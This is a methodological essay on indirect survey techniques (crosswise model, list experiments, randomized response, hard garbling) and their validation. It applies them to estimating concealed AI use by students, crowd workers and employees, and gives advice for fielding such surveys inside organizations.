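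Some false negatives in this study may be honest mistakes by owners who believed that the business had filed everything. But the interviewers read out a standard explanation of the rules, and in 87% of cases they spoke with the person who knew most about the business's taxes. Markhof and colleagues also tested respondents' knowledge of the tax rules and found that it didn't alter the results. Mistakes in the official records would make all the methods look worse, but they can't explain why false positives rose from 5% to 27% when only the method changed.

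### Cheating at dice

Höglinger and Jann, two of the researchers behind the Swiss student survey, ran an experiment in which participants could cheat. In late 2013, they recruited people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed answers from 6,152 of them. Everyone received $1 and could win another $2 in one of two dice games.

In the roll-a-six game, participants rolled a die on the screen and won if they reported a six. The software recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. In the prediction game, participants silently predicted the roll, clicked, and then said whether they had been right. Nobody could prove that an individual had cheated, but the researchers could estimate how many had. Only one person in six guesses right by luck, so if 42% claim to have won, about 25% must have cheated. People who admit to losing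 can't have cheated, so any cheating that a method estimates among them is a false positive. Subtraction then gives the false negative rate, assuming that honest winners produce false positives as often as honest losers. Höglinger and Jann reached the same conclusions when they assumed that honest winners produce none.

After the game, each participant answered a question about having cheated, using one of four methods chosen at random:

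| Game | Method | Estimate | False negatives | False positives | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (about 26% cheated) | Direct question | 2% | 90% | 0% | 79% |
| | Crosswise model | 15% | 72% | 11% | 73% |
| | Unrelated question | 4% | 85% | 0% | 78% |
| | Forced response | 1% | 91% | −2% | 76% |
| Roll-a-six (about 5% cheated) | Direct question | 4% | 29% | 1% | 98% |
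| | Crosswise model | 14% | 47% | 12% | 86% |
| | Unrelated question | 5% | 45% | 3% | 95% |
| | Forced response | −2% | 59% | −4% | 97% |

The crosswise model's estimates were almost the same in both games, although about five times as many people cheated in the first. Its false positive rate was also about the same, which suggests that a fairly fixed share of people couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions. In the roll-a-six game, about 11 of the 14 percentage points in the model's estimate came from people who hadn't cheated.

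The same survey also asked about shoplifting, tax evasion and failing to vote, which made five items with the two games. The crosswise model gave the highest estimate on four of them, so it would clearly have ranked first under the more-is-better assumption. It would also have ranked first if the methods' estimates had been compared with the true total in the prediction game.

I think the crosswise model did better in the prediction game than its share of correct classifications suggests. Its 73% is not meaningfully worse than the roughly 74% that would come from assuming nobody cheated. It identified 28% of the cheaters, compared with 10% for the direct question, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference (p = 0.004). The share of people it classified as cheaters was 17 points higher among cheaters than among honest players, compared with a gap of 10 points for the direct question,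 so its estimate probably responded a bit more to actual cheating. In the roll-a-six game, the direct question did much better on this measure, with a gap of 70 points compared with 41 for the crosswise model.

The direct question did so much better in the second game because about 71% of cheaters confessed, compared with 10% in the prediction game. Participants could guess that the software knew what they had rolled, so lying again may have seemed pointless. The few people who cheat when someone can find out may also be less embarrassed about it. If the first explanation is right, staff who use a company AI account that keeps logs may be more honest in a direct survey than staff who use ChatGPT on their own phones.

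In the roll-a-six game, the indirect methods all got fewer confessions than the direct question, although none of the differences is clearly significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that the protection meant to make confessing safe also makes it safe to lie, because someone who would have felt obliged to tell the truth if it could be checked can use the coin to conceal a lie.

### Voters who didn't vote

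Only two research projects have checked list experiments against individual records, as far as Bursztyn and colleagues know. One is the Ugandan study. In the other, Kuhn and Vivyan surveyed 3,455 New Zealanders by mail and 3,189 Londoners online about failing to vote in the 2017 New Zealand and UK elections. They then checked whether 3,451 of the New Zealanders and 2,595 of the Londoners had voted, using the official registers on which election staff mark who has voted.

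The list had four election-related activities, such as discussing the election with friends, and the treatment group's list also included voting. In the table below, not voting is the sensitive conduct.

| Survey | Method | Estimate | Truth | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Direct question | 4% | 6% | 29% | 0% |
| New Zealand | List experiment | 10% | 6% | 39% | 8% |
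| London | Direct question | 10% | 13% | 27% | 2% |
| London | List experiment | 14% | 13% | 43% | 8% |

The London list's estimate was only one point from the truth because two errors largely offset each other: it missed 43% of the nonvoters, and about half of the people it counted as nonvoters had voted. Few respondents were nonvoters, so the false negative rates are too imprecise to show that the list made people less honest, but they give no sign that it made people more honest, which was the reason for using it.

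Kuhn and Vivyan found evidence in London that many of the errors came from people who gave a plausible number without really counting. The respondents in both places were relatively well educated, so office staff may not do much better.

A list experiment can still be the better choice if many people lie when asked directly. Suppose 30% of staff conceal AI use and the London error rates for the list apply. The list would misclassify fewer people than a direct question only if more than about 62% of those who conceal their use deny it when asked directly. If 10% conceal it, the list would do worse even if all of them lied. This calculation ignores the list's much larger standard error, which is a further disadvantage.

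A lot depends on how often people lie when asked directly, which varies widely. The comparisons collected by Bursztyn and colleagues include false negative rates of 18% for smoking during pregnancy and 33% for smoking among female soldiers, as well as the 85% for Ugandan tax evasion and the 90% for the prediction game. Nobody can say in advance where concealed AI use falls in this range. I would guess it is closer to the smoking figures if a company has never punished anyone for it, and closer to the tax evasion figure if the company has dismissed someone.

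### Samples in which everyone did it

Some researchers sample only people whose records show that they did the thing. This makes it easy to measure false negatives but impossible to measure false positives. Bursztyn and colleagues list several such comparisons, including these:

| Study | Respondents | Admitted directly | Estimate with randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolter and Preisendörfer, 2013 | Convicted offenders | 58% | 60% |
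| Kirchner, 2015 | Recipients of unemployment benefits | 87% | 85% |
| van der Heijden and colleagues, 2000 | People who had committed social security fraud | 25% in person, 19% on a computer | 43% and 49%, with two designs |

Randomized response made no difference for the offenders or the benefit recipients. The best evidence for it is the fraud study, where its estimate was about twice as high as the one from a direct question. However, in a design like the two-coin one, people who ignored the question and answered at random would give an estimate of 50%. If everyone in the sample is guilty, those random answers look like honest admissions. Including a few people who had not committed fraud would have shown whether the method produced real admissions or random answers.

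Randomized response can also make people less honest. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and two colleagues tested it in several experiments. In one, participants could cheat when grading their own test. In the group asked directly, 61% cheated and 27% admitted it. In the randomized response group, 55% cheated, but the method's estimate was 3%. In another experiment, 23% of participants lied about their location. The direct question gave an estimate of 19%, and randomized response gave minus 26%.

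For example, if a coin toss forces half of all respondents to say "yes", an estimate of −26% means that only 37% of all respondents said "yes". According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the experiments suggest that the elaborate procedure makes a question seem more sensitive. An employee who has never worried about using ChatGPT may start to worry when the survey uses a spinner to protect the answer.

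Respondents who understand the instructions for randomized response don't necessarily trust it. In a 2011 study by Coutts and Jann that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of respondents said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

### Questions about things nobody has done

Few organizations can check individual answers, but any survey can include a question about something almost nobody has done (a known-zero item), like the anchor question for the crosswise model. If a method's estimate for that item is well above zero, the method produces false positives.

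Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model with 1,685 members of a German online panel. They asked whether respondents had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is extremely rare in Germany. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported receiving a donated organ, and 2 of 547 reported having Chagas disease. The crosswise model produced estimates of 8% and 5%.

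In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for heavy drinking was 12 points higher than the direct one. Given the result for Chagas disease, nobody can know how much of that difference came from more honest answers, though the more-is-better assumption would count all of it. Subtracting 8 points from the crosswise estimate would also be wrong, because random answers inflate an estimate less when the conduct is common.

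In *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) repeated the test with 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, adding dengue fever as a third item. Across both surveys, the crosswise estimates for the three items averaged 10.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points.

List experiments did better. Five of the six list estimates were statistically compatible with zero, and the exception was 9.6% for a donated organ in the Swiss survey. This may be partly because lists are so imprecise. With groups of this size and the variance assumed in the earlier examples, each estimate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a false positive rate of 5% would usually go unnoticed. But Wolter and Diekmann also tested all the items together, which would probably have revealed a bias as large as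 the crosswise model's. Other researchers have had worse results. In Singapore, Riambau and Ostwald (2020) put an invitation to dinner with the prime minister on a list and got an estimate of 12%.

Direct questions have this problem too. In the Swiss survey, between 1.8% and 3% of people asked directly claimed to have had each of these rare conditions. The figures fell by about half when Wolter and Diekmann left out respondents who had rushed through the survey in under seven minutes.

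Known-zero items measure how often a method wrongly counts people as having done something, but they can't show whether people who have done it admit it. A method could pass even if every respondent denied everything. The results can also mislead if respondents misunderstand the items. Wolter and Diekmann speculate that some of the Swiss respondents may have thought the organ question was about being *willing* to donate.

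### Can the crosswise model be repaired?

Some researchers still rate the crosswise model highly. In *A Strong Validation of the Crosswise Model*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) tested it on cheating they had induced in an experiment and called the model "a very promising indirect questioning technique". Their experiment, like the prediction game, gave them a benchmark for the answers. Höglinger and Jann list the study among the individual-level validations, but point out that such studies hadn't focused on separating false negatives from false positives. A favorable total can hide many of both, as it did in the prediction game.

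A stronger defense is that much of the crosswise model's trouble comes from faults that a survey designer can fix. Wolter and Diekmann asked a separate group the harmless questions directly and compared the answers with the probabilities that the formula assumed. Questions about months of birth mostly came out close to the assumed figures. Others didn't:

| Harmless question | Assumed "yes" | Students | Swiss panel |
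|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's birthday is in January or February | 16.2% | 17.9% | 15.7% |
| Mother's birthday is on the 1st to 6th of a month | 19.7% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Father's birthday is on the 1st to 6th of a month | 19.7% | 26.9% | 29.6% |
| Mother's house number starts with 1 to 6 | 84.5% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

The problem in the second row can cause a large error by itself. If the formula uses 19.7% when the real figure is 27%, the crosswise estimate for something nobody has done is 12%, even when everyone follows the instructions. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured figures instead of the assumed ones, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, while the Swiss false positives fell but did not disappear.

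Carelessness seems to explain most of the remaining error in the Swiss survey. 58% of respondents spent less than 30 seconds on the screen that explained the method, compared with 27% of the students, and those who rushed had false positive estimates about 13 points higher. Asking people whether they had answered at random didn't help, since fewer than 5% admitted it for any item and correcting for those answers barely changed the results.

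Better explanations might help more. In the Swiss survey, people rated how well they understood the method on a five-point scale, and each additional point was associated with a false-positive rate about 5 percentage points lower. Requiring respondents to answer a practice question correctly before continuing might produce the same improvement, though people who understand a method may just be more careful in general. Among the students, self-rated understanding made no difference.

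A well-run crosswise survey would therefore use birth months, measure their frequency in a separate group, have respondents practice, and include a known-zero item to correct for any remaining confusion. These steps would reduce false positives but not necessarily false negatives. Even in the prediction game, the crosswise model's best result here, 72% of the cheaters went uncounted.

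## What indirect surveys of AI use have found

So far, researchers have used indirect surveys of AI use mainly to ask students whether they cheat with it. One team has also surveyed online crowd workers and could compare their answers with the ChatGPT histories of a similar group.

### Students and cheating

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The conditions resembled those of a staff survey because the university's schools sent the invitations and students who cheated repeatedly faced expulsion. The control group saw four harmless statements. A second group saw these plus "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT", and a third saw the four plus a statement about intending to do so in the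 future. The control group was then asked directly about both the cheating and the intention.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted this design for UK undergraduates in August 2024. Newton recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed list answers from 1,256 of them. The added statement was "I used AI tools to cheat on any of my university assessments", covering the last 12 months. The table shows both studies' results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

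| Study | Conduct | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Has cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% (7% to 12%) | 23.7% (10% to 37%) |
| Nguyen and Goto | Intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% (19% to 26%) | 21.6% (8% to 35%) |
| Newton | Cheated with AI in the last 12 months | 8.9% (7% to 11%) | 21.9% (9% to 35%) |
| Newton | Same, AI users only | 11.0% (8% to 14%) | 26.4% (12% to 41%) |

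In both studies, the list more than doubled the estimate of past cheating. The gap was 14 percentage points (standard error 7) in Vietnam and 13 points (standard error about 6.6) in the UK, each only just statistically significant. Pooling the two gives a gap of 13.5 points (standard error 4.8), which chance is unlikely to explain.

Careless answers could explain part of the Vietnamese gap. If 20% of the students had picked a number at random, the expected list estimate for past cheating would be about 18%, even if all the others answered the list and the direct question consistently. But the same carelessness should have raised the list estimate for intentions to about 28%, and the actual estimate was 21.6%. This shortfall is only weak evidence against carelessness, because both list estimates have standard errors of about 7 points. Students may have admitted their intentions so freely because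 a university can't punish an intention.

The Vietnamese subgroup results are too imprecise to use. Nguyen and Goto report that women cheat more in later years of study. They estimate that about 33% of women in higher grades cheat, 43 points more than among newly enrolled women, which implies an estimate of −10% for the newly enrolled. Given the number of women in the sample, that estimate has a standard error of at least 13 points, so the true share could easily be zero or 15%.

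Newton used six harmless statements and merged the lowest and highest answers on the longer list into one option, "0 or 7", so that nobody had to reveal that all seven statements were true. Newton counted this option as 0, which gave both groups seven options with the same values. Random answers therefore average 3 in each group and cancel out. Because random answers pull the estimate toward zero instead of toward 50%, they can't explain why the list gave a higher figure.

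The difference in answer options is a more likely explanation. The direct question also let students say that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% chose this. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to either count the statement or leave it out. If all of them had counted it, the list estimate would have been about 18% even if students were no more honest than on the direct question. The actual estimate of 21.9% is well within chance error of that.

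Students' descriptions of what they did show that they interpreted the word "cheat" differently. One student who asked ChatGPT for an essay plan called it "not cheating". Another, who used AI to turn research notes into a first draft and then rewrote it, thought this technically was cheating. Yet 85% of the students said they knew their university's rules. An employer that asks about "misuse" or "inappropriate use" would have the same problem.

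Newton also found that people can misread the list format. The pilot survey included an attention check with six statements, of which only the fifth was true. Many participants entered "5", the position of the true statement, instead of "1", the number of true statements. For the main survey, Newton added an example and labeled the statements with letters. Participants were still not randomly split into the two groups, which was another weakness. Newton recruited the groups one after the other, in separate batches of about 100 people. The groups had similar demographics, but a difference of only 0.05 in the average number of harmless statements they counted as true would shift the estimate by 5 percentage points.

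A much larger survey, published in *Science* in May 2026 by Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues, gave a much lower figure. It covered more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities in spring 2024. In an interview with Chirikov, Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley reports an indirect estimate that at least 9% had used AI to cheat. The estimate was 7% for monthly users of AI and 26% for daily users.

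Kapoor gives the 9% as a share of students who used AI, not of all students. About two thirds of the students used it, so about 6% of all students would have cheated with it. The other figures fit this reading. About 40% of the AI users used it less than once a month. If they cheated at no higher a rate than monthly users, and 9% of all students had cheated, then about 18% of the more regular users would have to have cheated, which would require a large share of them to be daily users.

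Newton's list estimate for AI users, from a survey a few months later, is almost three times the American 9%, and its confidence interval excludes 9%. The American figure is closer to the 11% that Newton got by asking AI users directly. This comparison shows that an indirect method doesn't always produce a high number, but it can't show which estimate is better because the countries, universities and questions differed. Chirikov calls the American numbers conservative because students had to recognize that their use wasn't allowed.

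Randomized response has been used less in this area. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Jörling and colleagues, 2025) applied it to unauthorized AI use in examinations, with 498 students from three faculties of a large European university. The abstract gives no percentage, and a sample this size can support only a rough one. With the 75% and 25% rates used earlier and a true prevalence of 20%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 28% if everyone followed the instructions, which many people in the Swiss student survey apparently didn't do.

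### Crowd workers and their ChatGPT histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada in July 2026 for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). The sensitive item was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Of the 504 people randomly assigned to answer it directly, 11.3% said yes (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%). A double list experiment with the other 1,996 gave an estimate of 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%).

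The difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant, and about 8% of respondents answering at random would be enough to produce it. Respondents to the list experiment had to solve a practice example before continuing, and Blair and Imai's test found no design effect on either list. From the survey alone, one would probably conclude that about one worker in eight had used AI on a study and that few were hiding it.

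Sehgal and colleagues analyzed data from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories and Prolific submission records. They used timestamps to find the messages each worker sent to ChatGPT during a Prolific study. An AI model then judged whether ChatGPT's reply had answered part of the study or materially contributed to an answer. By this measure, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

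In a follow-up with 500 of the survey respondents, 63.4% used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these weekly users resembled the donors, at least $0.634 \times 0.684 = 43\%$ of the survey sample had used AI on a study, even if no one else had. That is three times the list estimate and almost four times the direct one. It would mean that about two thirds of the people who had used AI left it out of their count, even though the list protected them.

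The calculation depends on how closely the donors resemble the survey respondents. Of 2,884 eligible people in the study that first collected the chat histories, 767 donated theirs, and 408 of those also supplied usable Prolific records. Those 408 people are 14% of the eligible group, so self-selection could matter a lot. But if the list estimate of 14.2% is right, only about 15% of the eligible people who dropped out can have used ChatGPT on a study, compared with 68% of the donors. A difference that large seems unlikely, especially since people with something to hide had a reason not to share their chats. Among the 767, those who shared their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't.

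A bigger concern is that the donors may have done more studies than the survey respondents. The donors had made about 1,750 submissions each, on average, during the period covered by their chat histories. Excluding the heaviest tenth of donors, those who had used ChatGPT on a study had done so on six or seven submissions. A person who used it on 6 of 1,750 submissions would have a slightly better than even chance of not having used it in the first 175. The survey respondents were fairly experienced too, since people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented, but if they had done far fewer studies than the donors, the 43% is too high.

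Other gaps in the data make the estimate too low. About three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect their histories from those services. The calculation also assumes that the 37% of survey respondents who used ChatGPT less than weekly had never used any AI tool on a study.

Errors by the AI model that classified the chats could inflate the 68.4%, because a single false positive counts a person as having used ChatGPT on a study. One of the researchers checked 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. The model classified a little over half of the overlapping submissions as assisted, so if all 12 disagreements were false positives, about a fifth of the "assisted" classifications would be wrong. Even if every worker counted as a user had only one submission classified as assisted, the 68.4% would then fall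 to about 54% and the 43% to 34%, which is still more than twice the list estimate. The error rate could be higher for occasional users, though, because the checked sample probably came mostly from heavy users, who supply most of the submissions.

Forgetting could explain the entire gap. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions. If everyone else had forgotten their few uses, or thought them too minor to mention, only about 9% of the survey sample would report any use ($0.634 \times 0.135$), which is below both survey estimates. A worker who asked ChatGPT one question during one study in 2024 might answer "no" in 2026 without intending to deceive.

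The wording may have encouraged this. Someone who had ChatGPT explain a passage and suggest one answer may not think that it helped "complete" the study. The sensitive item also had no time period, while all six harmless statements concerned the past 30 days or the respondent's most recent study. Some people in the list experiment may have assumed that the sensitive item also covered only recent use. On the other hand, the researchers counted assistance whether or not the study allowed it, so the 68.4% may include people who used ChatGPT because a study told them to.

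Forgetting and wording would lower the direct and the list estimates alike, which fits the small difference between them. Fear would fit only if the list did little to reassure people, as seems to have happened in Uganda. The workers may not have had much to fear, since their chats showed an explicit ban on AI for only 61 of the 7,100 assisted submissions. (Many other studies may have banned it in instructions that nobody pasted into ChatGPT.)

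The 14.2% is therefore very probably too low for the question as written, but the gap between it and 43% doesn't measure lying. An indirect method removes reasons to lie but doesn't help people remember, so it can't make answers about whether someone has *ever* used AI reliable.

### Share of people and share of tasks

The same data from Sehgal and colleagues can make AI use look almost universal or almost absent, depending on what one counts:

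| Measure | Result for the 408 donors |
|---|---|
| People who used ChatGPT on at least one submission | 68.4% |
| People who used it on at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Submissions with ChatGPT assistance | 1.0% |
| Share of assisted submissions from the top 5% of workers | 64.1% |
| Submissions with assistance, leaving out those workers | 0.4% |

The share of people who have ever done something rises with the number of opportunities. If every worker had used ChatGPT on a random 1% of submissions, half would have used it at least once after 69 submissions, and practically all after 1,750. The actual share, 68.4%, is lower only because use was so uneven across workers. An employer that asks whether workers have ever used AI will get a higher figure each year even if the rate per task stays the same, as it roughly did here for more than three years.

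The top 5% were 21 people who averaged about 217 assisted submissions each. They made far more submissions than the others, so even they used ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their submissions. An organization that wanted fewer tasks done with AI could, in principle, get most of that reduction by talking to a few people. A list experiment can't identify those people, and if the sensitive item asks for a yes or no, it can't show that they exist, because someone with 217 uses adds as much to the estimate as someone with one.

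Asking how often people use AI would show this, but the results would depend heavily on who was sampled. A random group of 20 of these workers has about a one in three chance of including no one from the top 5%, and the expected rate per submission would then be 0.4% instead of 1.0%. With 50 people, the chance is still about 7%. The usual standard error would often be too small to reveal the problem, because answers vary little in a sample without heavy users.

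The American student survey shows a milder version of the same effect. Daily AI users were less than four times as likely as monthly users to have cheated with AI, although they used it perhaps 20 or 30 times as often. The two groups could differ much more in the number of assignments they cheated on than in the share of people who cheated.

The share of people is useful for planning training or rewriting a policy that most staff have broken at least once. An employer needs the share of tasks to estimate how many client documents contain AI-written text, or how many AI errors there might be to find. Multiplying the number of submissions by 68% would overstate the number of assisted submissions by a factor of 68.

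The Prolific records also show that a count of complaints would miss nearly all of this use. Researchers on the platform approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions that came up for a payment decision in studies confirmed to ban AI. Some researchers may have noticed the AI use and not minded, but counting rejections would have detected almost none of it.

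### What this says about employees

No published survey seems to have used an indirect method to ask employees or members of a profession about AI use. Research on workplaces still relies on direct questions, some of which don't allow an honest admission. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organization, asked whether people knew of any policy on AI tools. The possible answers were "Yes, and follows it", "Aware but unclear on details" and "Not aware of any policy", so someone who knew the policy and broke it had no truthful option.

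University teachers are one of the few professional groups whose self-reported AI use researchers have compared with other people's predictions. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked teachers and students at German universities how often they used AI for six academic tasks, such as writing and translating, and had each group predict the other's answers. Each group had fewer than 130 people. Both groups predicted more use than the other reported, much as the Chicago students attributed more AI use to their peers than to themselves. The researchers rewarded predictions that matched the other group's reports, not its actual use, so the gap could come from overestimation, underreporting or both, as in Chicago.

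*Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* describes experiments on hiring, where the risks are closer to those employees face. In the experiments, 1,678 people applied for a small paid job and had to weigh the benefits of using AI against the disapproval of evaluators. Such experiments can show what makes people hide AI use, but not how common hiding it is in any company.

People who hide AI use from those around them may still admit it to researchers. In an online survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 180 users of large language models directly about secret use, and 62% reported some. That is far above the 9% to 11% of students and crowd workers who said yes to the direct questions above, although secret use can mean hiding it from a friend or a teacher as well as from an employer. An outside researcher's question doesn't threaten anyone's job, and "secret use" sounds less accusatory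 than "cheating", so a direct question from a trusted outsider could uncover more concealed use than a list experiment run by the employer.

Surveys of students and crowd workers are a poor guide to how much AI use employees conceal. The student surveys measured conduct that the students themselves regarded as cheating, which is narrower than concealed AI use. Crowd workers have no manager or colleagues to impress, and if a submission is rejected, they lose a small payment or, at worst, access to the platform. Fear could therefore make the gap between direct and indirect answers larger in an office than on Prolific, though the gap could be smaller or even reversed in a company that rewards AI use.

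These surveys are more useful for judging how well people cope with the methods. Workers on Prolific answer surveys regularly, and those in the list experiment had to pass a practice question. Office staff who see a list experiment for the first time, between meetings, will probably make at least as many mistakes.

AI use in offices is probably also concentrated among a few people, since some jobs and some people are much better suited to it than others. But the 1% rate almost certainly doesn't apply to offices. Participants in Prolific studies typically give their own opinions or judgments, and many studies take only minutes, so ChatGPT saves them little effort. It saves much more when someone has to draft a report or summarize a contract.

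## Fielding the survey inside an organization

No published survey seems to have asked employees about AI use indirectly, so an employer that wants to estimate concealed use this way has to adapt methods built for other settings. Researchers developed most of these methods for public surveys, in which the person asking has no power over the person answering, whereas an employer can dismiss people for what they admit.

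Leaving names off the form doesn't make a staff survey anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population. In a firm of 2,000, department, job grade and year of joining would probably single out many people too.

Staff also talk to each other, so people who take the survey later may already have heard about the questions. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to survey garment workers in Bangladesh one production floor at a time, so that workers couldn't discuss the survey before taking it. An office can get a similar effect by keeping the survey open for only a few days.

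### When the total is the threat

Indirect methods hide individual answers but are designed to reveal the total. If a survey found that 30% of staff conceal AI use, the employer could block every AI site or install monitoring software on all laptops, which would also affect employees who never hid anything. An employee who fully trusts the method's privacy may therefore still want the total to be low.

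With 400 crosswise respondents, switching one answer moves the estimate by only half a percentage point, but a group-chat message saying "just tick 'same'" could move it much more. If the true prevalence is 25% and 10% of respondents follow that advice, the expected estimate falls to 17.5%. List experiments have the same weakness. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) notes that people could come under pressure to give the smallest plausible number every time.

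No survey method can fix this, because the total does expose the group. The employer can only limit what it will do with the result, and say so before anyone answers. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a related problem in which a misbehaving employee can threaten anyone who might report them. According to the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, bosses who respond too strongly to reports shut down communication. The working paper recommends getting people to complain first, then scaling up enforcement without revealing more about who complained.

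For AI use, this suggests that an employer should respond to the first survey with changes such as approved tools or clearer rules. If it responds with a crackdown, it probably won't learn much from the second survey.

### Who runs it and who sees the answers

The first decision is who holds the raw answers, because staff will judge the rest of the survey by it. An outside body should run the survey under a contract that gives the employer only agreed tables. In the garment study by Boudreau and colleagues, a research institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh collected all the data. Its interviewers phoned workers outside working hours, at a time when they could talk privately. An office survey could use a web page that staff open on their own phones, off the company network.

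Employees will probably also answer more honestly on a web page than to an interviewer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment in which 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

The outside body can still suffer a leak or come under pressure from the client that pays it. In *Secure computation of surveys*, Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues describe a system that divides the computation among a few parties and hides what respondents entered. They designed it around a survey of salaries in computer science departments. Such a system protects respondents, though few employees could verify that it does.

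The invitation should state who holds the data and what the employer will get, but only briefly, because dwelling on anonymity can make the question seem more dangerous.

### The item, the period and the population

The sensitive item should describe conduct and avoid words like "cheat" or "misuse" that people interpret differently. It could read, "In the past 30 days, I used an AI tool for work and kept it from my employer." The survey has to define "AI tool", including whether a word processor's grammar checker counts, and specify whether not mentioning the use counts as keeping it from the employer. Asking about the past 30 days rather than "ever" reduces forgetting and makes it possible to compare one survey with the next.

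The survey population needs an equally careful definition, such as "all staff on the payroll on 1 March". "AI users" would be an unclear denominator because people who hide their use may also deny being users.

Some employers will want to soften the question with an opening such as "People differ in how openly they use AI." Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence for such openings as mixed and suggest keeping them under 25 words. In one study of four sensitive topics, forgiving wording made no consistent difference.

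In a small pilot, researchers should ask people to explain the item in their own words and to say which answer they think their employer would like. If people disagree about which answer the employer would like, researchers can't assume that people only underreport.

### Choosing a method and a sample size

The method should suit the likely reason for hiding. If people fear dismissal, the best options are a ballot box or hard garbling run by a trusted outsider. If they mainly fear colleagues' opinions, a list experiment or the crosswise model may be enough. If the problem is self-image, a question about colleagues is a useful supplement.

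Respondents also have to understand the method. *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques* compared four indirect methods and found that all were harder to understand than a direct question, though the crosswise model was the easiest. Respondents who understood a method better did not feel more protected by it, so a pilot should test comprehension and perceived privacy separately.

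Sample size often determines the choice. The table shows how many replies are needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points if the true prevalence is 30% and everyone follows the instructions.

| Method | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question or ballot box | 320 |
| Hard garbling, 20% flipped, exact number fixed in advance | 400 |
| Hard garbling, 20% flipped, separate lottery for each person | 590 |
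| Crosswise model, three birth months | 1,480 |
| Double list experiment, with similar lists | 1,710 |

If 60% of staff reply, a firm needs almost 2,500 employees to reach this precision with the crosswise model. A smaller firm should accept a wider interval or use a ballot box.

### Checks inside the questionnaire

The harmless statements must concern things the employer can't look up. An employee's own birthday is in the personnel file, and the birthdays of a spouse or children may be in the insurance records. A mother's birthday is safer for most people. A separate small group should respond to the harmless statements directly, to check the assumed probabilities.

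Everyone should then solve a practice question. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) found in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* that these two measures can reduce false positives among highly educated respondents. They also called for instructions that suit less-educated people, so a company with both an office and a warehouse should test its instructions in both places.

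The survey also needs at least one known-zero item in the same format as the sensitive one. An employer can write such an item more easily than other researchers because it can ask about a fact in its own records. "I attended the company training day in Lisbon last month" is believable, harmless and false for everyone if no such event took place. The firm can also include an item with a known share above zero, such as having joined more than five years ago, to check whether the method estimates that share correctly.

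A random group of respondents should get a direct question. This takes little effort, and without it nobody can tell whether the indirect method changed the results. In several of the validation studies, the direct question was also more accurate than the indirect method.

The last step before fieldwork is to write an analysis plan. Markhof and colleagues point out that registering a single measure in advance stops researchers from picking the most striking result, but also hides how much the results depend on the measure. They recommend registering the entire procedure, including how to combine several measures. An employer's plan should also specify how to handle responses from people who rush, what counts as a failed known-zero item, and the smallest group whose results will be reported separately. If the outside body holds the plan, a manager can't ask for a breakdown by team after seeing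 the total.

### Hard garbling

When randomized response uses a coin or a spinner, respondents add the noise themselves, and they can refuse to say "yes" when the device tells them to. Chassang and Zehnder (2019) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that, in theory, this makes the method no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. Once most people with nothing to report refuse to give a forced "yes", a "yes" comes mainly from people who do have something to report, so those people stop saying "yes" too.

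Hard garbling prevents this by having the software add the noise. The software always records a "yes" as "yes", but it changes a "no" to "yes" with a known probability $g$. Some innocent people will therefore be on record as "yes", whatever anyone answers.

The estimate subtracts the added answers from the observed share of "yes", $\hat\lambda$, and rescales the rest:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat\lambda - g}{1 - g}.$$

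If the software flips 20% of "no" answers and 38% of the records say "yes", the estimate is $(0.38 - 0.20)/0.80 = 22.5\%$.

How well this protects people depends on how common the conduct is. If a share $q$ of respondents mean "yes", the chance that a recorded "yes" was intended is

$$\frac{q}{q + g(1 - q)}.$$

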